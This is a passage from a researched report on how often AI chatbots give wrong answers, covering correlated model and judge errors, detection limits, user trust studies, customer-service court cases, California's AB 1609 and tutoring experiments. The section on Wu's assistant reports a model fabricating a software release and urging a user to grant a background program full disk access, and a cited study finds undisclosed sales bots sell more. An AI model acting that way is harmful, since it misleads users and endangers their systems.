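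- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 math problems to 67 models. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, so no vote could have scored above 94.8%. With so few cases the figure is imprecise, and a faulty answer key would also make every model look wrong.
- On forecasting questions, the errors of three models had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

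Models used as judges also tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, k correlated votes are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) independent ones, which gives 2.2 for this panel and only about 2.6 for an unlimited number of such judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be matters of opinion, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed.

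For two judges, there is an exact formula. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to calculate how often both accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each judge accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 20% and their errors are independent, both accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for the written verdicts of 15 open models, both accept 8%.

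Picking judges from different developers hardly helped. In one version of the test, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula suggests that a company would usually gain more by choosing a more accurate judge than by choosing one from a different developer. With the correlation at 0.25, cutting each judge's error rate from 20% to 15% would reduce shared errors from 8% to 5.4%.

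Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A deployer can give both judges a claim and its opposite, such as "this ticket is refundable" and "this ticket is not refundable". If both judges accept both claims, they must both be wrong about one of them. The check misses the error if both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their verdicts are then consistent.

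When models make the same mistakes, majority voting suffers more than using disagreement to flag possible errors. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so in about nine in ten cases where the majority was wrong, at least one model had given the right answer. A company could catch most of the errors by sending every split vote to a person, but with 15 models it would also send many questions the majority had answered correctly.

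A single judge model can make the same errors as the chatbot. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. A company that uses a judge to estimate its chatbot's failure rate has to correct for this overrating.

### What can a detector learn from examples?

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* what a detector could learn in principle. They represent each possible world as a language, meaning the set of statements true in that world. They give the detector the candidate worlds without identifying the real one. The detector receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also test whether the chatbot would produce a given statement. After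 each example, it outputs a guess about whether the chatbot can produce a false statement. It succeeds if its guesses are always right from some point on.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector given only true statements can learn to catch false ones exactly when it could identify the real world from a collection of candidate worlds, each with its own set of true statements. For most collections, it can't. A true example rules out every world in which it is false, but no number of true examples can rule out a world in which they are all true and some extra statements are true as well. If the chatbot invents a right to a refund, a detector given only examples of genuine rights may be unable to tell the invention from a genuine right missing from its examples.

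Detecting errors becomes possible when the detector also sees false statements labeled as false. Suppose every possible statement eventually arrives with a correct label, true or false. The detector waits for a statement that is labeled false and that the chatbot would produce. Such a statement will turn up if and only if the chatbot ever errs. This works for every countable collection of worlds, meaning any that could be written as a numbered list.

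Neither theorem is much help in judging a finished product. A deployer already knows that the chatbot makes mistakes and needs to know whether the reply about to go out is one of them, but the theorems concern only whether it ever makes a mistake. The impossibility result applies to a detector that has only true examples, while a grounding check has the policy page and a judge model has been trained on plenty of text about what is false. The positive result assumes that someone labels every possible statement, and a detector with such a list could look up the answer. That result also sets no limit on how long the detector may take.

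A company should collect labeled examples of its own chatbot's mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They trained a detector on labeled claims to find those that two models had wrongly accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on claims from the same datasets, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on claims from new datasets. A detector trained on mistakes about refunds might therefore be little help in catching mistakes about baggage.

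### Can users tell?

People are poor at spotting errors when they have only the reply to go on. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the chance that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were right. When they read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60. Under the bell-curve assumption, a user with that accuracy would have to distrust about 70% of good replies to catch 80% of errors. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information that the explanations didn't convey.

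Confident wording raised people's trust. Longer explanations also made people surer that an answer was right, but no better at telling whether it was (AUROC 0.54, compared with 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure"). When Steyvers and colleagues matched the phrase to the model's internal probability, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, probably because few of them knew the subject well enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Pupils using a chatbot tutor often lack that knowledge too.

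These models are old, so newer studies are a better guide to how people respond today. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 people saw chatbot replies about gardening, math or medicine with various confidence labels, percentages or sources. These indicators slightly affected how accurate people thought the reply was. The effect disappeared once people learned whether the reply was correct, but users don't learn this when a failure goes undetected. People were skeptical of medical replies whatever the indicator. In separate interviews, some took "85% confidence" to mean an 85% chance of being right, while others thought 85% of the reply was accurate. One said high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked, so she wouldn't need to.

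Showing users a model's stated confidence can also make them too sure of themselves. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people who saw a model's answer and its stated confidence improved their accuracy from 62% to 70%, but their confidence rose from 69% to 85%.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information, found that trust helps when the chatbot is right and hurts when it is wrong. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), health workers followed 85% of correct answers and 59% of incorrect ones. The chatbot's persona also matters. Health workers followed 90% of its incorrect advice when it presented itself as a friend, but 9.1% when it spoke for the health department. These last two figures seem to rest on very few answers, since 9.1% is one in eleven, but the difference is large enough to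 justify a bigger study.

### Errors that turn into plausible statements

All these checks depend on the model's inputs being sound and on the checks running. Both conditions failed in the personal assistant that Wu studied. Four of the 22 incidents were fabrications, which Wu attributes to the models' normal behavior of writing fluent text from whatever they receive. The invented crisis at Hugging Face, for example, began with one malformed character in a web page.

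In another incident, the system stored an automatic alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question about half an hour later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task and told him to give a background program full access to his disk. An evening digest announced a software release that had never happened. The model had received a list of unlabeled research papers and inferred that the user's project had shipped. The papers were accurate, so checking them for errors would not have revealed the mistake.

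Sixty-seven of the automated checks that kept passing could not have failed, because they had been running empty commands for months. Wu discovered this only after deliberately breaking something to test a new check. In a review of the first 15 incidents, the automated audits in place beforehand would have fully prevented none of them, although the checks added afterwards would block most repeats of 13.

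Wu also set up a model to read and criticize the previous day's output as a human reader would. The model found real problems, including a fabrication. It also had two bugs, one of which made it report that a complete text had been cut short.

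## What has happened in customer service?

Companies that run support chatbots rarely publish how often the replies are wrong. They usually publish a containment rate or a resolution rate, neither of which measures accuracy.

### What counts as a resolved conversation?

The containment rate is the share of conversations that end without a member of staff joining. The resolution rate is meant to be stricter, counting only conversations in which the chatbot solved the customer's problem. But the software can't detect whether the problem was solved, so the company needs a rule for deciding. When Intercom, a maker of support software, launched its bot Fin in 2023 at $0.99 per resolution, it counted both confirmed resolutions, in which the customer said the answer had helped, and assumed resolutions, in which the customer left after the last answer without asking for more help.

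A customer who believes a wrong answer also leaves without asking for more help.

| How the conversation ends | Contained? | Resolved, if silence counts? | Did the chatbot solve the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer gets a right answer and leaves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The customer gets a wrong answer, believes it and leaves | Yes | Yes | No |
| The customer gives up and closes the window | Yes | Yes | No |
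| The chatbot declines and hands over to staff | No | No | No, but staff may |

In the earlier example, a company's chatbot handles 100,000 conversations with 95% accuracy. With the detector on, its containment rate is 87.5% and 2,000 bad replies reach customers. Switching the detector off would raise containment to 100% and the number of bad replies to 5,000. A manager who saw only the containment rate would think the product had improved.

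Some companies also track how many customers come back with the same problem. This is better, but it finds only the failures that customers notice. A customer who is told that a refund will arrive in five days will write again if it doesn't, but one who is wrongly told that they aren't entitled to a refund may never write again.

A vendor that charges per resolved conversation can earn money from a wrong answer. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), Zendesk, another maker of support software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. Businesses therefore aren't charged for failures the chatbot passes on, but they can still be charged when a customer leaves with a wrong answer, because no human joins that conversation.

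### Failures that became public

Court cases and news stories are a poor guide to how often chatbots fail, because somebody has to notice the failure and then pursue it. Suppose the illustrative company's 100,000 conversations take place over a year, one in ten of the 2,000 affected customers notices the mistake, and one in 1,000 of those goes to a court or a journalist. The company would then have one public incident every five years on average.

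The news also favors funny failures. In January 2024, the delivery company DPD's chatbot swore at a customer and wrote a poem about how useless it was, and newspapers around the world covered it. The poem was not going to mislead anyone. A wrong delivery date would have caused the customer more trouble, but newspapers would not have covered it.

The best-known case involves Air Canada. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the real rule, which excluded claims made after travel.

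Moffatt flew and then applied for the discount with a screenshot of the conversation, but the airline refused. It admitted that the chatbot had used misleading words and offered him a $200 coupon, which he turned down. He took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission." He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply. The airline also said Moffatt could have found the right rule by following the link. Rivers answered that customers have no reason to know that one part of a website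 is accurate and another is not.

In February 2024, the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed Moffatt a duty to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate and had not done so. The tribunal awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. Getting this result took 15 months and depended on a screenshot that Moffatt had kept.

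*Moffatt v. Air Canada* may not involve AI hallucination, although people often cite it as an example. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The reply could have been a sentence that an employee wrote and nobody corrected. Rivers's reasoning doesn't depend on whether an employee or an AI wrote it.

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about local rules. Lecher (2024), a reporter for The Markup, tested it for *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law*. The chatbot said that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in New York. A shop owner who asks whether they can refuse cash probably doesn't know the rule,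 so they are unlikely to notice that the answer is wrong.

The city added stronger warnings and kept the chatbot online. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he intended to shut it down to save money and called it unusable. No one knows how many landlords or employers had followed its advice by then.

**Cursor.** In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI code editor, were logged out whenever they switched computers. When one of them contacted support, a reply signed "Sam" said that a new security policy allowed only one device per subscription. Sam was a chatbot, the policy did not exist, and the logouts were caused by a technical fault. *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (Edwards, 2025, Ars Technica) reports that users announced on Reddit that they were canceling their subscriptions. A co-founder apologized, and the company said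 it would label AI-written support emails.

The failure became known within hours because many customers had the same problem at once and could discuss it with each other. A single customer with an unusual problem would probably have believed Sam. The label gives customers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't make the replies more accurate.

A 2026 case seems not to have depended on anyone losing money. Aesthetify, a German company that offers Botox and laser treatments, had a website chatbot that made appointments and answered questions. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that the chatbot told people the two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The two doctors did not hold those titles.

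The claimant sought an injunction under Germany's law on unfair competition. According to the law firm CMS, the company argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's statements, a defense similar to Air Canada's. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected that argument on May 12, 2026. According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, the court treated the replies as the company's own conduct, so a misleading reply is the company's own breach. The judgment was not yet final in early June.

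This kind of case can address failures that the people affected never notice. Patients have no reason to doubt a clinic's description of its own doctors, and most would never check it. In a case like Moffatt's, by contrast, the customer has to discover the error, prove a loss and sue.

In all four cases, the deployer knew the right answer or could have looked it up. The airline had its fare rules, the city had its laws, and the clinic knew its own doctors' qualifications. Grounding checks are best at catching this kind of error. So the public record mostly covers chatbots that lacked a fairly basic safeguard, and it provides little evidence of how well-built ones fail.

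### Companies that automated and then brought staff back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the boldest early claims for an unattended chatbot. In a February 2024 press release, it said that its assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of all its customer service chats, and was doing the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents. It also said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents and finished in under two minutes instead of 11, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%.

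The drop in repeat inquiries is the most informative of these figures, because customers who notice a wrong answer tend to come back. But the figure is Klarna's own and covers only one month, and the company published no error rate. The chatbot may also have received easier questions than the staff did, which would make its conversations shorter regardless of its quality.

In May 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight, which lowered quality. The company began recruiting people for flexible remote support work, so that customers could always reach a human when the chatbot wasn't enough. Many news stories overstated this change as a retreat from AI. In November 2025, Klarna said the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents, more than at its launch, and had saved $60 million.

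Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its job cuts for a different reason. In July 2025, it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August, the bank apologized, told the 45 employees they could stay, and said its assessment had not adequately accounted for all relevant business considerations.

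The bank seems to have misjudged how much work the bot was taking off its staff, though nothing in this episode shows that the bot gave wrong answers. A containment figure should at least measure that reduction in work, but staff can get more calls even in a week when the bot contains many, if the total is growing faster. A bot can also create work if customers who leave without an answer call back, or if it turns short questions into long complaints.

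Both companies kept their chatbots, and companies have good reasons to use them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis for legislators considering restrictions, accepts that chatbots handle large numbers of routine questions quickly, cheaply and at any hour. A customer who wants to track a parcel at midnight is better off with a chatbot than with a closed phone line. An open phone line doesn't guarantee a right answer either, as the audits of Medicare and tax lines showed.

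### What happens when staff see the reply first?

The best field evidence on AI in customer service is about tools that assist human agents. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents at a company that sells business software. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. The company gave them a tool, built on a GPT-3 model, that read each conversation and suggested replies, which the agents could send, edit or ignore.

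The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet, and compare each agent's results before and after getting it. This design is weaker than random assignment because managers chose who got the tool and when. But it separates the tool's effect from fixed differences between agents and from changes that affected everyone.

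Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The gain was about 30% for less experienced and less skilled agents, who improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the model had learned from the best agents' conversations and passed their methods on to everyone else, which would explain why the best agents had little to gain.

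Agents followed fewer than 40% of the suggestions. Some of the rest were probably fine, so this doesn't give an error rate, but an unattended chatbot would have sent every suggestion. The study shows that an old and fairly unreliable model can be useful when somebody who knows the product reads its suggestions first, much as Dale and Reiter argued in 2020 and 2023. Quality fell slightly among the best agents, which suggests that even they sometimes accepted a suggestion worse than what they would have written.

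The study provides little evidence about what would have happened without the agents. Its main measure also has the weakness described earlier, because a customer who accepts a wrong answer lets the agent close the issue and move on to the next.

Experiments on unattended chatbots in real businesses are scarcer, and the best known predates generative models. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive a sales call from a person or a voice bot. When the bot did not disclose that it was a bot, it sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it said so at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%, which shows why a business might prefer not to mention that its agent is a machine. The experiment measured sales, so it can't show whether the bot told customers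 the truth.

Most published figures on generative chatbots that work alone come from the companies that run or sell them. The figures show that these chatbots can handle a large share of a company's conversations, sometimes for years, but they don't measure how many of those conversations left the customer believing something false.

### Is the operator liable for what an AI writes?

The chatbots in the Moffatt and Hamm cases described their own companies' business. A Munich case raised the harder question of who is responsible when an AI uses other people's web pages to write about a third party.

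On May 28, 2026, the regional court in Munich ruled on a request by two related publishing companies for an injunction against Google (LG München I, 2026). When someone typed the publisher's name into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". For that search, an AI overview, the summary that Google displays above its results, began by confirming that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps and frequent name changes, and included advice for readers on what to do.

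The overview had mixed up the publisher with other companies. It cited a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher. As with the hallucinated claims in HalluHard, the source was real but did not support the statement.

Google argued that it was acting as a search engine. Under German case law, a search engine is liable for other people's content only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. Google added that users could see from the links that the content came from third parties, and that people know not to trust AI blindly.

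The court rejected this for several reasons:

- The overview was in the AI's own words and had its own structure, with a summary, a list of typical tricks and advice. Some of its claims appeared on none of the linked pages.
- Only Google had any influence over the AI and its algorithms.
- A search engine can't investigate every page it finds, but Google could compare its own overview with the pages on which the overview was based.
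- The owners of those pages had not made the false claims, so the publisher could not have sued them. If Google were not responsible either, the victim might have had nobody to hold to account.

The court accepted that users could check the links, but held that a person who makes a statement isn't usually excused because others could disprove it. It compared users with newspaper readers who see only the front page. It also said that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Any deployer that relies on a warning such as "AI can make mistakes" faces the same difficulty, because the chatbot would save users very little time if they checked each reply.

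The comparison the court expected of Google is a grounding check. The court left open whether Google had to make one before anyone complained, because the publisher had complained. The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on February 2, 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they used the online form. A search on February 10 still produced a similar text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Google later argued that the text had changed through machine learning and that there was no longer anything to forbid. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the court answered that similar content could reappear at any time because of the AI's "black box" character.

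The court forbade most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and ordered Google to pay 80% of the court costs. It awarded no damages because the publishers had asked only for an injunction. Connor, writing for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, reports that Google said it would appeal and that the ruling was not yet final.

Someone who searched, believed the overview's warning and bought their magazines elsewhere would never have known the warning was false. The failure came to light because it also harmed a company, which had lawyers and a reason to look itself up, and which sued.

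Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the ruling as the accountability that AI needs. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), doubts that putting search results into sentences should make the provider their author, since search engines have always organized information automatically. It also warns that direct liability could encourage providers to block too much.

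Grünecker prefers a decision that a Berlin court made four days later. A perfume distributor had objected to AI texts in Google's search that recommended cheaper "scent twins" of its brands. LG Berlin II (2026) dismissed its trademark and competition claims. According to SKW Schwarz, the court found that users would see the texts as a form of search result rather than Google's own advertising. Google doesn't sell perfume, and each statement in the overview had a link to a matching result.

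The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. SKW Schwarz argues that both courts asked whether the text looks like a search result or a statement by the provider. The facts differed, because the Munich overview contained made-up claims while the Berlin texts stayed close to their sources. One case was also about reputation and the other mainly about trademarks.

A company would have trouble using the Berlin argument to defend an ordinary support chatbot. The chatbot answers on the company's own website about the company's products, so customers can reasonably take its replies as the company's. Courts in two countries have rejected the defense that a chatbot's statements are not the company's. But one was a small-claims tribunal, whose rulings don't bind other courts, and the German courts' judgments were still open to challenge in June 2026.

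### California's right to reach a person

California's AB 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 28, 2026, requires large businesses to offer a way out of a chatbot conversation from January 1, 2027, but it doesn't regulate what the chatbot says.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue and to customers whose account address is in California. During regular business hours, customers must be able to ask for a person with a simple command, menu choice or spoken request. The business must then make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to give them an appointment within one business day. After that, it must also try not to leave anyone on hold for more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. It must not pass its chatbot off as a human.

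The law's text sets a maximum penalty of $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, though PYMNTS reports a maximum of $5,000 per violation and GovBuddy's summary gives $10,000. Only public prosecutors can sue under the law, so a customer stuck with a chatbot can complain but can't bring a claim under it.

Whether the penalties deter a large company depends on how prosecutors count violations. A single penalty of $5,000 is 0.001% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. If every customer who waits too long is a separate violation, 1,000 such customers could cost a company just under $10 million. California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter from 19 business groups, asked legislators to rule out penalties per customer or per call. The final text doesn't rule them out, but it also doesn't specify that each call is a separate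 violation.

The law has many exceptions. It excuses companies during outages and emergencies. It doesn't cover hospitals' communications about care and billing, credit reporting agencies, or some phone and water services. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to emails, web forms or voicemail. A company also meets the good-faith standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it designed to comply with the law. A company with long queues could therefore stay within the law if its staffing plan was sensible.

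*Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly*, from the office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, argues for the law on the grounds that chatbots handle routine requests well but struggle with anything that requires judgment, and that customers can spend hours stuck in loops. For someone who needs a prescription refilled or a utility account restored, that is more than a nuisance. The Communications Workers of America, a union whose members answer customers' calls, sponsored the bill. The union has an obvious interest in preserving those jobs, but that doesn't make the complaint false.

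The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) says in its summary that chatbots have become common "and everybody hates them". Its evidence includes a 2024 survey of 594 consumers, taken from a company executive's column, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. The survey measured what people expected of chatbots then, and customers who have only used bad ones may underrate a good one. The committee also quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said in 2025 that AI customer support "does not make mistakes". The banking tests described earlier show that this was far from true.

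The Chamber objected in its letter that fixed time limits rush staff, which leads to more mistakes, and make it harder to deal with urgent calls first. It added that companies might have to employ enough people for their busiest hour all day. The Chamber wanted the duty to apply only after the chatbot had tried and failed to help, but legislators rejected that condition, so a customer can ask for a person straight away. They accepted some other requests, including the definition of residence by account address and the explicit exception for power cuts and outages.

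InternetWorks, a group of online companies quoted in the Senate analysis, feared that the bill would discourage companies from offering helpful AI tools at all. Business Software Alliance's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026) made the narrower objection that the same corporate client could be covered on a shared support page but not on a dedicated line, because the law exempts phone lines and chats that serve only business customers. This seems a fair criticism of the drafting, but the inconsistency doesn't affect the protection of ordinary consumers.

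Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), testimony from a libertarian think tank, criticized an earlier version of the bill. The drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) show that this version allowed only five minutes to connect a customer. Legislators later tripled the limit and added the appointment option, which met part of the objection. The Reason Foundation also pointed out that companies did not have to record or report their response times, so prosecutors would have to build a case from customers' complaints. This objection still applies, because the enacted law has no such requirement either. The law also dropped the complaint process that the earlier version would have made companies set up.

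The Reason Foundation would prefer a standard based on whether customers get their problems solved, by a human or a machine. In principle this is a better target than waiting time, because being connected quickly doesn't help a customer who then gets a wrong answer. But a company would have to show that it had solved the problems, and if it could use a resolution rate that counts a customer's silence as success, its undetected failures would count in its favor.

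AB 1609 has a related gap, since it helps only customers who know that the chatbot has failed them. Moffatt had no reason to ask for a person after reading a clear and friendly reply about bereavement fares. The law also doesn't help at night, when a chatbot may be the only service available.

The law could still reduce undetected failures indirectly. Large companies will now need staff to take over conversations anyway, so running a cautious chatbot will cost them less. But the law doesn't require them to make their chatbots more cautious, and a company worried about the 15-minute limit might instead tune its chatbot to answer more questions itself.

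## What happens in tutoring and in games?

A pupil who learns a wrong rule from a chatbot tutor gets no clear sign that something is wrong, unlike a customer whose refund never arrives. The pupil may give wrong answers for weeks before a teacher marks one, and may never connect the lost marks with the chatbot. In games, players notice many of a character's mistakes immediately, and most of those mistakes don't matter.

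### Can learners spot a tutor's mistakes?

People ask a tutor about things they don't understand, so they often lack the knowledge to check the reply. To test how much this matters, Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make factual errors about the topic the learner was studying. According to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), 177 college students and adult learners used it while solving practice problems, and they also had an online textbook and a search engine. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports.

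Learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Some may have noticed errors without reporting them, but a bonus gave them a reason to report. Learners who encountered errors solved 25–30% of the practice problems, while those whose chatbot made none solved 60–66%. The study was quasi-experimental, so other differences between the groups may have contributed, but a gap of more than 30 points is hard to explain by those differences alone.

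Many learners checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This works for people who know the subject, but beginners have few beliefs that a reply could contradict. Learners who trusted the chatbot less caught more errors. Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots reported fewer errors. Errors most harmed the practice results of women and of people who knew little about statistics. Li suggests keeping such chatbots out of a course until students have learned the basics.

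Warnings and shorter replies help somewhat. In a follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that people caught more logical errors when the chatbot wrote less. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led people to adopt fewer wrong replies, but it gave them no way to tell which replies to doubt, and its effects on learning were mixed.

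*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined a model's feedback on statistics exams. In one case, the model brought birds and fish into a question about cats and dogs, which would confuse a student but probably not mislead one. According to the paper, convincing explanations that are wrong or leave out something essential are a greater concern, because students may absorb them without noticing the problem.

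Two experiments on math practice found less harm from errors. In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues showed some participants explanations with arithmetic mistakes and wrong final answers. These participants learned less than those who saw correct explanations, but more than those who saw only the correct answer. A mistake in the last line of a calculation can leave the method intact, whereas Li's planted errors were about the subject itself.

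In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues split 252 learners into four groups, which received feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, or no feedback at all. Learners improved significantly when the feedback was always right and, surprisingly, when it was always wrong. The researchers think learners in the always-wrong group noticed the errors and thought harder, because they spent more time on the problems and reported more confusion. The group with errors half the time did not improve significantly. Errors are easier to notice when a tutor is always wrong, whereas learners may come to trust a tutor that is often right and then accept its mistakes. But each group had only about 63 people, and the tests before and after used identical questions, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

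A tutor can also miss the pupil's mistake. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. A tutor that praises the answer also confirms the method, which would turn 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) found that models tend to treat a correct answer as proof of correct reasoning. In one test, Gemini 3 Flash detected 93.5% of reasoning errors in solutions with wrong final answers, but 83% when the final answer was right. The test used models' solutions to competition problems, so the figures may differ for pupils' work. Teachers can reduce the problem by choosing numbers for which the usual mistakes give a wrong answer.

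### Why a correct reply can still fail

A pupil who gets the answer from a chatbot can finish an exercise without learning how to do it. The best-known evidence comes from a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023, where Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran four 90-minute math sessions for nearly 1,000 pupils for their paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practiced, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had practiced.

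The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. One group had only books and notes. Another had GPT Base, a plain chatbot running on GPT-4 with the practice problem in its instructions. The third had GPT Tutor, the same model with teacher-written solutions, a list of common mistakes and an instruction to give hints instead of answers. Their scores, out of 100, were:

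| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

Pupils with the plain chatbot did better in practice but 17% worse in the exam than those without any chatbot, yet they did not believe they had learned less. Pupils with GPT Tutor thought it had improved their exam results, although they scored about the same as pupils with books. Both groups misjudged the chatbot's effect on their learning, just as Li's learners failed to notice factual errors.

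GPT Base also often gave wrong answers. The pupils' most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent this ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, the chatbot was right 51% of the time. So the pupils' poor exam results could have come from wrong answers or from relying on the chatbot.

Bastani and colleagues concluded that reliance on the chatbot was the main cause of the exam loss. On problems where the chatbot was often wrong, pupils did much worse in practice, but not clearly worse on the matching exam problem. Still, their estimates are consistent with both reliance and chatbot errors contributing. Multiplying the effect of each kind of error by how often it occurred suggests that errors account for about a third of the exam loss, though the figure is too imprecise to rule out zero. Comparing the trial's two chatbots can't separate the causes,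 because GPT Tutor was both given the solutions and instructed to withhold them.

The same estimates suggest that if GPT Base always answered correctly, it would raise practice scores by about 36 points, as much as GPT Tutor did. It would lower exam scores by an estimated 3.5 points, which is not statistically different from zero. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school math than GPT-4 did in 2023, so they have largely solved the problem of wrong answers. They may have made the problem of copying worse, since pupils now have more right answers to copy.

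A plain chatbot doesn't always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose some of the students to have access to ordinary ChatGPT. Those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, both times without AI. The first gain is about a third of a question on a five-question test.

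These students mostly asked ChatGPT to explain concepts, while the Turkish pupils mostly asked for answers. Contractor and Reyes found that students who had ChatGPT write for them submitted better essays that day, but did no better than students without AI when they wrote unaided a week later. The students chose how to use the tool, so those who delegated the writing may already have been less interested. They made up only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people.

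### When a human tutor reads the reply first

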